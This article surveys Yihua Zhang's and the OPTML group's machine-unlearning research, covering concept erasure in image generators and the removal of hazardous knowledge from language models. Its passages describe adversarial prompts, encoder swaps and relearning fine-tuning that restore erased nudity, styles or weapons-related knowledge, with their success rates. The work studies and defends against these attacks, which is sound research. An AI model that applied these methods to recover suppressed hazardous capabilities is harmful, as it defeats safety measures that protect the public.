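# Yihua Zhang's view of machine unlearning as an AI safety tool and its limits

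## Yihua Zhang and the idea of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen data, concepts or knowledge while keeping its other abilities. A company might want an image generator to stop imitating a living painter, or a language model to lose what it learned about making pathogens. Training a new model without that material usually costs too much, so researchers try to edit the existing one.

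Yihua Zhang is a computer scientist who worked on machine unlearning as a doctoral student at Michigan State University, in Sijia Liu's OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning) group. The papers that Zhang led or co-wrote there support the view that unlearning is a useful tool for making AI safer, but that an erasure counts only if it withstands attempts to undo it through clever prompting or further training.

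### Zhang's route to unlearning

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 2019 and began a doctorate in 2022, according to Zhang's *CV*. Zhang's early papers were about optimization, the mathematics of finding the settings that minimize some measure of error. The main theme of the *Research Statement* on Zhang's website is bi-level optimization, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another and the outer problem depends on the solution of the inner one. Defending a model is a bi-level problem because the best weights for the defender depend on what an attacker would do against them.

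Adversarial training is the standard defence of that kind. Developers train the model on inputs that an attack has altered to fool it. This is slow because every training step needs a new attack, and in 2022 Zhang and colleagues recast the faster single-step version as a bi-level optimization problem. Zhang's paper the following year was on invariant risk minimization, a method for finding a model whose internal representation lets the same predictor do best in several training environments at once. Such a model is meant to rely on patterns that hold everywhere and ignore the quirks of one dataset.

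The group used both ideas again in its work on unlearning. It applied adversarial training to image generators. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated any later training of an unlearned language model as another environment in which the unlearning has to hold. Given this background, it is not surprising that they ask whether an erased concept stays erased when someone tries to restore it.

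Liu's group was publishing on unlearning by 2023, at first without Zhang. Zhang was third author of *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues), which proposes an unlearning method and was presented in 2024. From November 2023 to August 2024, Zhang was an intern at Cisco Research, working on unlearning for language models, diffusion models (the usual kind of image generator) and mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. Two Cisco researchers co-authored *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for erasing styles and objects from image generators. Zhang's next internship, at Meta from September 2024, was on recommendation systems.

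Michigan State University's *3 BME Graduate Students Honored in College of Engineering Awards* (2025) names Zhang as the computer science department's nominee for the engineering college's top doctoral research award. Liu's CV lists an IBM PhD fellowship for Zhang in the same year.

### The evidence for Zhang's view

Zhang has said very little about unlearning in the first person. The talks and tutorials on the CV, from 2022 to 2024, are all about optimization. The *Research Statement* doesn't mention unlearning either, but its newest references are from 2023, so Zhang seems to have written it before the first of the unlearning papers came out. No newer talk or post by Zhang on the subject appears to be public. That leaves two entries on the CV, the description of the Cisco job and a research interest in unlearning for "Copyright infringement, Harmful Content Removal". They show what Zhang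 wanted to use unlearning for, but not how well Zhang thinks it works.

Readers have to infer Zhang's view from the papers. Zhang is the first of eleven authors on *UnlearnCanvas* and usually the second or third author on the language-model papers. Zhang's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists four unlearning papers from 2024 to 2026, all with other first authors. The one paper there that Zhang leads, from 2026, is about recommendation. Zhang shares responsibility for the arguments in the joint papers, but nobody outside the group can tell which author argued for which point.

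Yihua Zhang is easily confused with Yimeng Zhang, a student in the same group who worked on the same subject, because many reference lists shorten both names to "Y. Zhang". Only the full names on a paper's title page tell them apart. Liu's CV, for example, includes a 2024 paper on attacking unlearned image generators whose first and fifth authors are both "Y. Zhang"; the first is Yimeng. Yimeng is also the first author of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, on which Yihua is fourth. On *UnlearnCanvas*, Yihua is first and Yimeng third. CSAuthors' automatically compiled page *Yihua Zhang* also mixes the unlearning papers with work by namesakes on optical receivers and orthodontic brackets.

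### From deleting data to deleting knowledge

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Much of the early motivation was legal, because European data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten, which they may exercise after a company has trained a model on their data.

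A simple way to comply is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model from scratch without the deleted records. This is certain to work because the new model is never trained on those records, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model, aiming for a result close to that of retraining with a fraction of the computation.

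"Close" has a precise meaning in this literature. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining without the forget set (the examples that define what the model should lose) yields a spread of possible models instead of a single one, and so does unlearning. For any set $R$ of possible models, let $P(R)$ be the probability that retraining produces a model in $R$, and $Q(R)$ the probability that unlearning does. The definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work requires, for every $R$,

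$$P(R)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,Q(R)+\delta,$$

and the same again with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both close to zero, a model that has unlearned the data is practically indistinguishable from one that never saw it.

This standard works well for privacy but poorly for safety. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with a toy dataset of shapes, in which the forget set holds one star and two circles. A model retrained without them gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain, but it still recognises the two circles because it has learned about circles from all the others. Under the formal definition, this is perfect unlearning. Similarly, a model that has perfectly unlearned three web pages about a pathogen may still have learned the same facts from a fourth.

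The paper proposes calling the first goal "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for a more ambitious one, in which a few examples represent a whole concept or behaviour and the edited model should match one that never saw any instance of it. Nearly all of Zhang's safety work is unlearning in this stricter sense. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every instance of a concept in a training set. Without that list, researchers cannot train the model they need for comparison, so they judge the edited model by its behaviour instead.

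### The objective

Most of the methods in these papers are variations on one formula. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, with Yihua Zhang as third author, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta\,|\,\mathcal{D}_f)\;+\;\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta\,|\,\mathcal{D}_r).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which start at their values in the trained model. $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set, and $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the retain set, the examples that define what the model should keep. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training error on the retain set. The number $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. At zero, only forgetting counts and nothing prevents damage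 to the rest of the model, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves the model almost unchanged.

The art lies mostly in the forget loss. The crudest choice is to run training in reverse and push the error on the forget set up. Two more refined versions recur in the papers on language models:

- Negative preference optimization borrows a technique for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, and uses only the "worse" half, which it fills with the forget set.
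- Representation misdirection leaves the answers alone and works further inside, pushing the model's internal representation of the forget text towards random vectors.

The formula has no term for where the knowledge sits in the weights or for how easily someone could recover it. An optimizer that finds an easy way to make the model fail on the forget set has therefore solved the problem as written, even if the knowledge is still there.

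### Suppression and removal

Most of the argument about unlearning concerns the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it. A model that suppresses knowledge stops showing it, but the knowledge is still in the weights and somebody can recover it. After removal, the knowledge is no longer in the weights, so recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it anew. The definition has to include this comparison of effort because a capable model can learn almost anything from enough examples. An unlearned model's ability to relearn a subject is therefore evidence of suppression only when relearning takes suspiciously little effort.

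The group's papers do not strictly distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. The stated aim of *UnlearnCanvas* is to prevent a model from generating images of an unwanted concept, which suppression would achieve. Fan and colleagues write about removing the influence of data and, a few lines later, about suppressing capabilities. By 2025, at least one paper explicitly set out the stricter standard. Wang and colleagues criticized existing approaches for removing knowledge only temporarily, and wrote that the removal of harmful or copyrighted material should ideally be permanent.

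Liu makes the fullest case for the strict standard in the lecture *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which Liu's website lists under *Talks & Workshops* as part of a December 2025 webinar series of the International Neural Network Society. The lecture draws on two papers that Zhang co-wrote, but the framing is Liu's, and there is no record of Zhang endorsing it word for word.

Liu contrasts unlearning with alignment, which in the lecture means training a model to respond in ways that fit human values. An aligned model may refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen but still contain the answer, which unlearning should remove. Liu adds that alignment relies on curated data to represent human values, and that poor data can teach the model accidental cues, while unlearning can work without such supervision. Above all, Liu wants forgetting to be "deep", meaning that nobody can easily reverse-engineer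 what the model has lost.

Liu illustrates the point with a story about a mother who asks her son to take the rubbish out. The bin is a long way off, so he hides the bag in his bedroom, and she praises him because she can no longer see any rubbish. When the room later begins to smell, she gives the dog a small sample of similar rubbish to sniff, and the dog finds the bag. The dog with its sample represents a relearning attack, in which brief further training of an unlearned model brings the lost knowledge back.

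Liu's other illustration uses a made-up table of names and ID numbers. After unlearning, the model answers "I don't know" when a user asks for Levi's number. An attacker then briefly trains the model on the records of two other people, and it gives Levi's number correctly.

The ID numbers are in one respect a better illustration than the rubbish. Nobody can work out Levi's number from two strangers' numbers, so if the model gives it after training on those two, it must have been in the weights all along. Rubbish that reappears might be new, because a dog can drag in more from the street. Real hazardous knowledge has the same problem, since training examples about virology teach some virology. An experimenter who sees the knowledge return has to ask how much of it came from those examples.

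Another problem with Liu's contrast is that it describes what unlearning should do. If current methods only suppress information, an unlearned model differs from an aligned one mainly in how its developers trained it to withhold that information. Liu lists whether an unlearned model truly forgets among the lecture's open problems.

Researchers use three tests to check whether a model has forgotten something. The mildest uses ordinary prompts that ask for the subject or style the model was supposed to forget. In the language-model papers on hazardous knowledge, the score is unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge, so a model that gets 30 per cent right scores 0.7. Researchers also check retainability, which is how well the model still does everything else, since a model that had lost all its abilities would easily pass the first check.

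Adversarial prompts are inputs designed to make the model produce what its developers trained it not to produce. They don't change the weights, and anyone who can type into the model can try them. Relearning changes the weights by briefly training the model to counteract the forget loss on a small part of the forget set. It requires more access, either a copy of the weights or a service that lets customers train the model further. Erased knowledge can also return without an attacker, even if a company keeps the model on its own servers. Wang and colleagues point out that companies routinely train their models further after unlearning to adapt them to particular tasks, and that even training on unrelated data can bring the knowledge back.

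## 2023 to 2024: erasing styles and objects from image generators

Concept erasure is unlearning that aims to stop an image generator from producing a particular style, object or kind of unsafe content. The generators here are diffusion models, which learn during training to predict the random noise that developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise it predicts at each step. In Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that most of this research uses, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a larger network called the U-Net uses those numbers to guide its noise predictions. Concept erasure usually changes the weights of one of these parts so that prompts for the concept no longer produce it.

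### SalUn

Unlearning methods designed for image classifiers worked poorly on image generators. In *SalUn* (2023), Fan and colleagues used four of them to try to make a small diffusion model forget aeroplanes. Two ruined the model's pictures of other things, and the remaining two did not stop it from drawing aeroplanes.

Their remedy was to change only the weights that matter most to the forget set. SalUn calculates how strongly the model's training error $\ell$ on the forget set would respond to a small change in each weight, and selects weight $\theta_i$ for editing if

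$$\left|\frac{\partial\, \ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\;\ge\;\gamma$$

at the original weights. The threshold $\gamma$ is usually the median, so SalUn edits half of the weights and freezes the rest. It then trains the unfrozen half to treat the forgotten concept as a different one, so that a prompt for an aeroplane might produce the noise predictions for a truck. The ordinary training error on the retain set protects everything else.

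Half of the weights is a fairly broad target, and a large gradient shows only that a weight affects the concept, not that the concept is stored there. But the choice of weights matters. When Fan and colleagues picked them at random, the model produced noisy images and drew the remaining classes worse.

The SalUn paper tested its method on unsafe content by running Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts from I2P, a public collection that tends to elicit inappropriate images, and counting exposed body parts with an automatic detector. SalUn produced the fewest in every category, compared with the original model and two earlier methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Forget-Me-Not. In tests on ten everyday objects, a classifier did not find the erased object in 99.82% of SalUn's images, compared with 99.40% for ESD and 42.54% for Forget-Me-Not. None of these prompts had been adapted to the edited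 model, so the results apply to ordinary use rather than attacks.

### UnlearnCanvas

Erasure methods were hard to compare because each paper chose its own few targets, and most judged style erasure only by showing example pictures. *UnlearnCanvas*, which Yihua Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, provided a common test for these methods.

The team collected 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used the photo-editing service Fotor to convert every photograph into 60 styles. Each picture has an object label and a style label, such as "dog" and "Van Gogh". The team then trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the collection to draw every object in every style, and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles.

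This benchmark uses classifiers to evaluate the results, so its styles must be easy to tell apart. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, recognised the intended style in only 56.7% of the pictures that a diffusion model generated, compared with 98.8% on *UnlearnCanvas*. The drawback is that "Van Gogh" here means one consistent Fotor effect, which is simpler to erase than everything a model has learned from a painter's actual work.

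The benchmark has three main measures:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures, generated from prompts for the erased target, that the classifier does not assign to that target.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct pictures for other concepts of the same type. If the target is Van Gogh, it shows whether the model can still imitate Picasso.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct pictures for concepts of the other type. If the target is Van Gogh, it shows whether a dog still looks like a dog.

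Zhang and colleagues applied nine erasure methods to 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, one target at a time, and kept the other ten styles for future work. All the experiments together took about 60,000 hours of GPU time. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Method | Styles: unlearning accuracy | Styles: in-domain | Styles: cross-domain | Objects: unlearning accuracy | Objects: in-domain | Objects: cross-domain |
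|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.48 | 56.77 | 46.60 | 45.64 | 90.63 | 73.46 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 |
| Concept ablation | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 |
| SEOT | 56.90 | 94.68 | 84.31 | 23.25 | 95.57 | 82.71 |
| SPM | 60.94 | 92.39 | 84.33 | 71.25 | 90.79 | 81.65 |
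| EraseDiff | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 |
| ScissorHands | 95.84 | 80.42 | 43.27 | 80.73 | 81.15 | 67.99 |

ESD and UCE (Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites some of the U-Net's weights in a single calculation) erase styles about equally well, with unlearning accuracies 0.18 percentage points apart. But UCE does more damage to the model's other abilities. Of 100 pictures in styles that the model was supposed to keep, about 81 come out right after ESD and only 60 after UCE. Of 100 pictures that should show a particular object, 94 do so after ESD and 48 after UCE. A developer who looked only at forgetting might well choose UCE despite this damage.

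However, ESD also loses about half of what it should keep when the target is an object. The paper concludes that cross-domain accuracy is harder to preserve than in-domain accuracy, but this holds for eight methods on objects and only six on styles. SalUn has the best balance overall, though some of its lead may come from tuning. The team searched systematically for the best settings for SalUn, which is the group's own method, but mostly kept the settings from ESD's original paper.

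Unlearning accuracy has an odd property, which is that a ruined picture counts as a success as long as the classifier does not see the target in it. ESD shows how this can mislead. In the notation of Yimeng Zhang and colleagues, ESD trains the model towards

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\varnothing)\;-\;\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\varnothing)\big],$$

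where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the model predicts in the unfinished picture $x_t$, $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $c$ is the concept and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The bracket is the difference that naming the concept makes, and ESD pushes the model the opposite way, with a strength of $\eta$. This moves the model away from the concept but not towards anything in particular. After ESD had erased an object, the model mostly drew vague textures, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". As a result, the sea was the one object that ESD seemed to have trouble erasing. SalUn, which substitutes other concepts, produced pictures that the classifier sorted into eleven different classes.

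### Adversarial prompts, narrow targets and repeated requests

Yihua Zhang and colleagues had already found in *To Generate or Not?* (2023) that adversarial prompts could make image generators produce unsafe pictures again after unlearning. When they put all nine methods through the same kind of attack, every one fell below 60% unlearning accuracy. UCE dropped from over 90% to below 50%, so good results on ordinary prompts were a poor guide to results under attack.

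Another test used narrower targets, since a rights holder might object to only one character in one style. The team tested whether each method could erase 50 object-style pairs, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. ESD erased 91.42% of the targets, but it kept only 4.88% of other objects in the same style (style consistency) and 14.72% of the same objects in other styles. SalUn kept 62.45% and 70.93% respectively, but erased only 42.21% of the targets. No method both erased the targets reliably and preserved the related images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ESD does so much damage because it learns what to forget from a single prompt, which doesn't define the target precisely enough.

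The scoring was also rather strict, since a picture counted as forgotten only if the classifier detected neither the object nor the style. A model prompted for a dog in Van Gogh's style would have failed if it produced an ordinary photograph of a dog, although that seems a good way to avoid combining the two.

Later work suggests that the damage to neighbours is not inevitable. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and erased an object in six styles, one after another. ESD and UCE scored 100% on forgetting but kept only 11.91% and 21.77% accuracy on the same object in the permitted styles. The paper's own method scored 91.13% on forgetting and kept 84.24% accuracy. It compares the model's internal representation of each picture with a running average for the object in permitted styles, and pushes only the forbidden combinations away from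 that average.

Zhang and colleagues also studied erasure requests that arrive one at a time, as they would at a company that receives complaints. They erased six styles in sequence and rechecked the earlier ones after each request. ESD's unlearning accuracy on the first style fell from 100% to 99%, 95%, 87%, 81% and finally 75%, while SalUn's fell from 84% to 64%. Accuracy dropped even though the team had only erased other styles and had not tried to restore the first one.

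They called this a rebound effect and read it as a sign of residual knowledge, meaning that some methods leave the model able to draw the target. This is the earliest result in Zhang's own work that points clearly to suppression instead of removal. The evidence is indirect because it comes from classifying the model's images, not examining its weights. By the sixth request, ESD had also reduced the model's accuracy on everything it should have kept (its retain accuracy) to 12.95%, and the classifier might label a badly broken picture as an erased style by accident. This is less of a concern for SalUn, whose retain accuracy was still 60.19%.

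Forget-Me-Not, UCE and ScissorHands showed no such revival of the first style, but this does not necessarily mean they unlearned better. UCE's retain accuracy fell from 81.42% to 29.38% after the second request and ended at 11.31%, while Forget-Me-Not's ended at 8.76%.

### AdvUnlearn

If adversarial prompts undo an erasure, an obvious response is to train against them. AdvUnlearn, the method that Yimeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with the two nested problems familiar from Yihua Zhang's earlier research:

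$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\,\text{near}\,c_e}\;\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c').$$

The inner problem is to find a prompt $c^*$, close to the erased concept's prompt $c_e$, that makes the edited model behave most like the original. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the model also fails on $c^*$. Training alternates between the two because each change to the weights may create a different weakness.

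The simple version of this idea badly damaged the pictures. The table below shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Attack success is the share of adversarial prompts that make the model produce nudity again. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones. Lower values are better for both.

| Model | Attack success | FID |
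|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with simple adversarial training | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn on the U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn on the text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| ESD on the text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 |

AdvUnlearn protects image quality with a retain set of 243 harmless prompts, on which the edited model has to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On the U-Net, this restored image quality but lost most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead cut attack success from ESD's 73.24% to 21.13%, while FID rose from 18.18 to 19.34 and the pictures matched their prompts a little less well. Attack success fell from 36% to 2% for the Van Gogh style and from 60% to 6% for churches.

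The balance depends on the weight given to the retain prompts. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased attack success on nudity from 13.18% to 36.63%, but the pictures followed their prompts better. Training with the full attack is also slow, at 78.57 seconds per step. Using a single-step attack cut this to 12.13 seconds but raised attack success to 28.87%.

In the table, SalUn resisted attacks on nudity better than AdvUnlearn, but its FID was double the original model's. Its robustness also did not extend to objects, since the same kind of attack succeeded 62% of the time for churches and 74% for parachutes.

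Another reason to doubt that AdvUnlearn removes anything is that it changes only the text encoder. The U-Net, which generates the image, keeps its original weights. The team presented this as an advantage because developers can plug the new encoder into other models. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, it reduced attack success from 95.74% to 16.20%. But anyone with the weights can also put the original encoder back, which would restore the original model. In the terms of the previous section, AdvUnlearn suppresses a concept robustly against people who can only enter prompts.

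AdvUnlearn remains vulnerable to an attack that bypasses words and directly optimises the encoder's numerical input, which succeeded 39.44% of the time on nudity and 48% on parachutes. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues point out that such an attack learns from pictures of the target and can represent objects that the model never saw in training, so its success does not prove that the concept had survived. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a rival method, lists AdvUnlearn among the defences that fail even against ordinary adversarial prompts.

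### Later work on reversing and auditing erasure

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The group tested its methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5, and according to *TEA* (2026), most of the training-based methods used as baselines do not apply to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture. Erasure methods have also improved. In experiments in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), three newer methods resisted adversarial prompts for nudity better than ESD and UCE. The most robust of the three switches off the neurons associated with the concept. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that fixed sets of test prompts can overestimate robustness, so such comparisons may still be too favorable.

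A more serious difficulty is that further training can undo erasure in image generators too. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers erased cars from a model, but after further training it generated cars again when given the prompt "A photo of an airplane". In another case, they erased ten celebrities and measured 16% resurgence after 1,000 training steps on only 50 images.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that the best safety methods of the time largely stopped working after further training, even on benign pictures. Benign pictures contain nothing unsafe to learn from, so this result, like the one with Liu's ID numbers, is stronger evidence of suppression than a successful attack that uses pictures of the target. Their method, ResAlign, simulates many kinds of further training during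 unlearning and adjusts the weights so that less of the harmful behaviour comes back. Liu's group took up the same problem in language models, and one of its methods was sharpness-aware unlearning.

Other researchers have tried to find out what is left in a model without retraining it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw it. They applied several independent tests to seven erasure methods. After UCE, a classifier found the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when they searched for the numerical input that best brought it back. With STEREO, which includes adversarial training, the second figure was 6.3%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52.8%, against 75.0% for UCE.

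STEREO did less well on a different test. Lu and colleagues had the original model complete the first 10 of the 50 steps in making a picture, then gave the unfinished picture to the edited model, which produced the erased concept 21.2% of the time. Because the unfinished picture already contains some information about the concept, this does not show that the edited model could have drawn it alone, but it does show that a method can pass one test of removal and fail another.

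In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, to find features that respond to a concept in the original model and respond less after erasure. They then added a few dozen of these features back while the edited model generated images, without changing its weights or the prompt. After erasure with UCE, cats returned in 76% of the test images and bicycles in 100%, while randomly chosen features brought back neither. Nudity often returned too, but most styles did not, and Monet's did not return after any of the six erasure methods.

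These figures are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues report the better of two variants for each case, and their detectors accepted some pictures with only the texture or parts of the target. The features also come from the original model, so the edited model may be using information that the researchers supplied. Failing to recover a concept isn't conclusive either. After UCE, Van Gogh's style returned in only 15% of cases in this audit, yet Lu and colleagues recovered it from a picture that the original model had worked on for just five steps.

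An audit would be more useful to developers if it predicted how a model behaves in normal use. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, calculates how much effort it takes to push the generator, step by step, into producing the erased concept. For nudity, the effort was 3.9 after UCE, 75.5 after ESD and 224.5 after a newer method, RECE. As the audit predicts, nudity appeared less often in models that required more effort, at rates of 16.4% for UCE, 9.8% for ESD and 1.4% for RECE in 1,500 new images from each model. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, the rank correlation between effort and how often the erased concept appeared was −0.76.

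Some developers now make the audit part of the erasure. The method in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) searches the model's internal representations for directions that still lead to the concept and edits the weights there. Attacks succeeded about a fifth as often as they did against the best competing method, on models including the newer SDXL and Flux. Since the method trains against its own kind of audit, a different kind would be a fairer test of whether the concept is gone.

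## 2024 to 2025: making erased knowledge harder to relearn in language models

Liu's group worked on language models and image generators at the same time. Its language-model papers are mostly about hazardous knowledge, and from 2025 they focus on keeping that knowledge from coming back after further training.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and an early version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, such as laboratory protocols for reconstructing viruses.

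Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right and has an unlearning effectiveness of 0.75. The group usually tests Zephyr-7B, a small open model, which scores 0.36 before unlearning according to Wang and colleagues. Results therefore range from about 0.36, when the model has forgotten nothing, to about 0.75, when it is guessing. Researchers still test Zephyr-7B on these questions, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does with a new method, so there is much more evidence about small models than about large ones.

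Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the subject, but less so for one that developers trained to do badly on it.

Their proposal was mainly for companies that keep their models' weights private. Such a company could unlearn hazardous knowledge before offering a model to the public, and again after a customer had trained it further. Approved virologists and security researchers would get the original model. The company would always make the last change to the weights. If a company publishes the weights, an attacker can change them afterward, so the unlearning has to withstand those changes.

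### NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the forget text less likely. It has no natural stopping point, because it can always make the text a little less likely, and its steps stay about the same size even when the text is already very unlikely. The model soon produces gibberish. Adding ordinary training on the retain set, a method called gradient difference, helps somewhat.

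Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the steps shrink. Its loss, which Ruiqi Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is

$$\ell_f=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the likelihood of the forget text $y$ under the current model divided by its likelihood under the original, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely, so training has little effect on text the model already fails to produce. With $\beta=1$, the factor is about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely.

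Later papers credit representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to Li and colleagues. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the representation of text $x$ at a chosen layer, its two losses are

$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2,\qquad \ell_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r}\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the representation of hazardous text towards a random vector $u$, scaled by $c$. The second keeps the representation of harmless text close to its value under the original weights $\theta_0$. Later layers then receive noise whenever the hazardous subject comes up. This does little damage on other subjects, but the later layers may still be able to use the knowledge if something repairs their input.

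### Relearning as a small change in the weights

Fan and colleagues treated relearning as a search for a change $\delta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u+\delta\,|\,\mathcal{D}_f').$$

$\mathcal{D}_f'$ is a small part of the forget set, and the relearning loss works against the forget loss. In the simplest case it is the forget loss with its sign reversed, so the attacker raises exactly what the developer lowered. A developer who expects this can train against it:

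$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta\,|\,\mathcal{D}_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta\,|\,\mathcal{D}_r).$$

The structure is the same as AdvUnlearn's, but here the imagined attacker changes the weights, by a distance of at most $\rho$, instead of the prompt.

Running a real attack at every training step would be slow, so the paper borrows a shortcut from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models cope with new data. Over a short enough distance, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

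$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla\ell_f(\theta).$$

The last term is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the gradient and is as long as the limit allows. The worst case is therefore

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|}.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient is $(3,4)$. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. With $\rho=0.01$, the worst change to the weights is $(0.006,0.008)$, and the loss rises by about $0.006\times3+0.008\times4=0.05$.

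That rise is always $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, so the developer is in effect minimizing

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

The second term penalizes steepness. If another model forgot equally well but had a gradient of length 1, the same attack would raise its loss by only 0.01, and the penalty now steers training toward that model. Lowering the penalty also involves the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes. Curvature matters because a point where the loss is flat offers little protection if the loss rises steeply nearby.

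In practice, each training step computes the gradient on a forget example, moves the weights by $\delta^*$ and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then restores the original weights and updates them using this second gradient together with the usual gradient from the retain set.

A real attacker, however, can change the weights by more than $\rho$. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, and a change of that length, spread evenly over seven billion weights, would alter each by about one ten-millionth. When they raised $\rho$ to 0.1 on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting copyrighted books and news, the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 35.48 to 23.91. A developer therefore can't simply prepare for a much stronger attack without losing more of the knowledge the model should keep.

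### How well the defence works

The next table gives Zephyr-7B's results on the biology questions. General accuracy is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before any attack. The other columns show unlearning effectiveness without an attack and after one pass through 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set.

| Method | General accuracy | No attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples |
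|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
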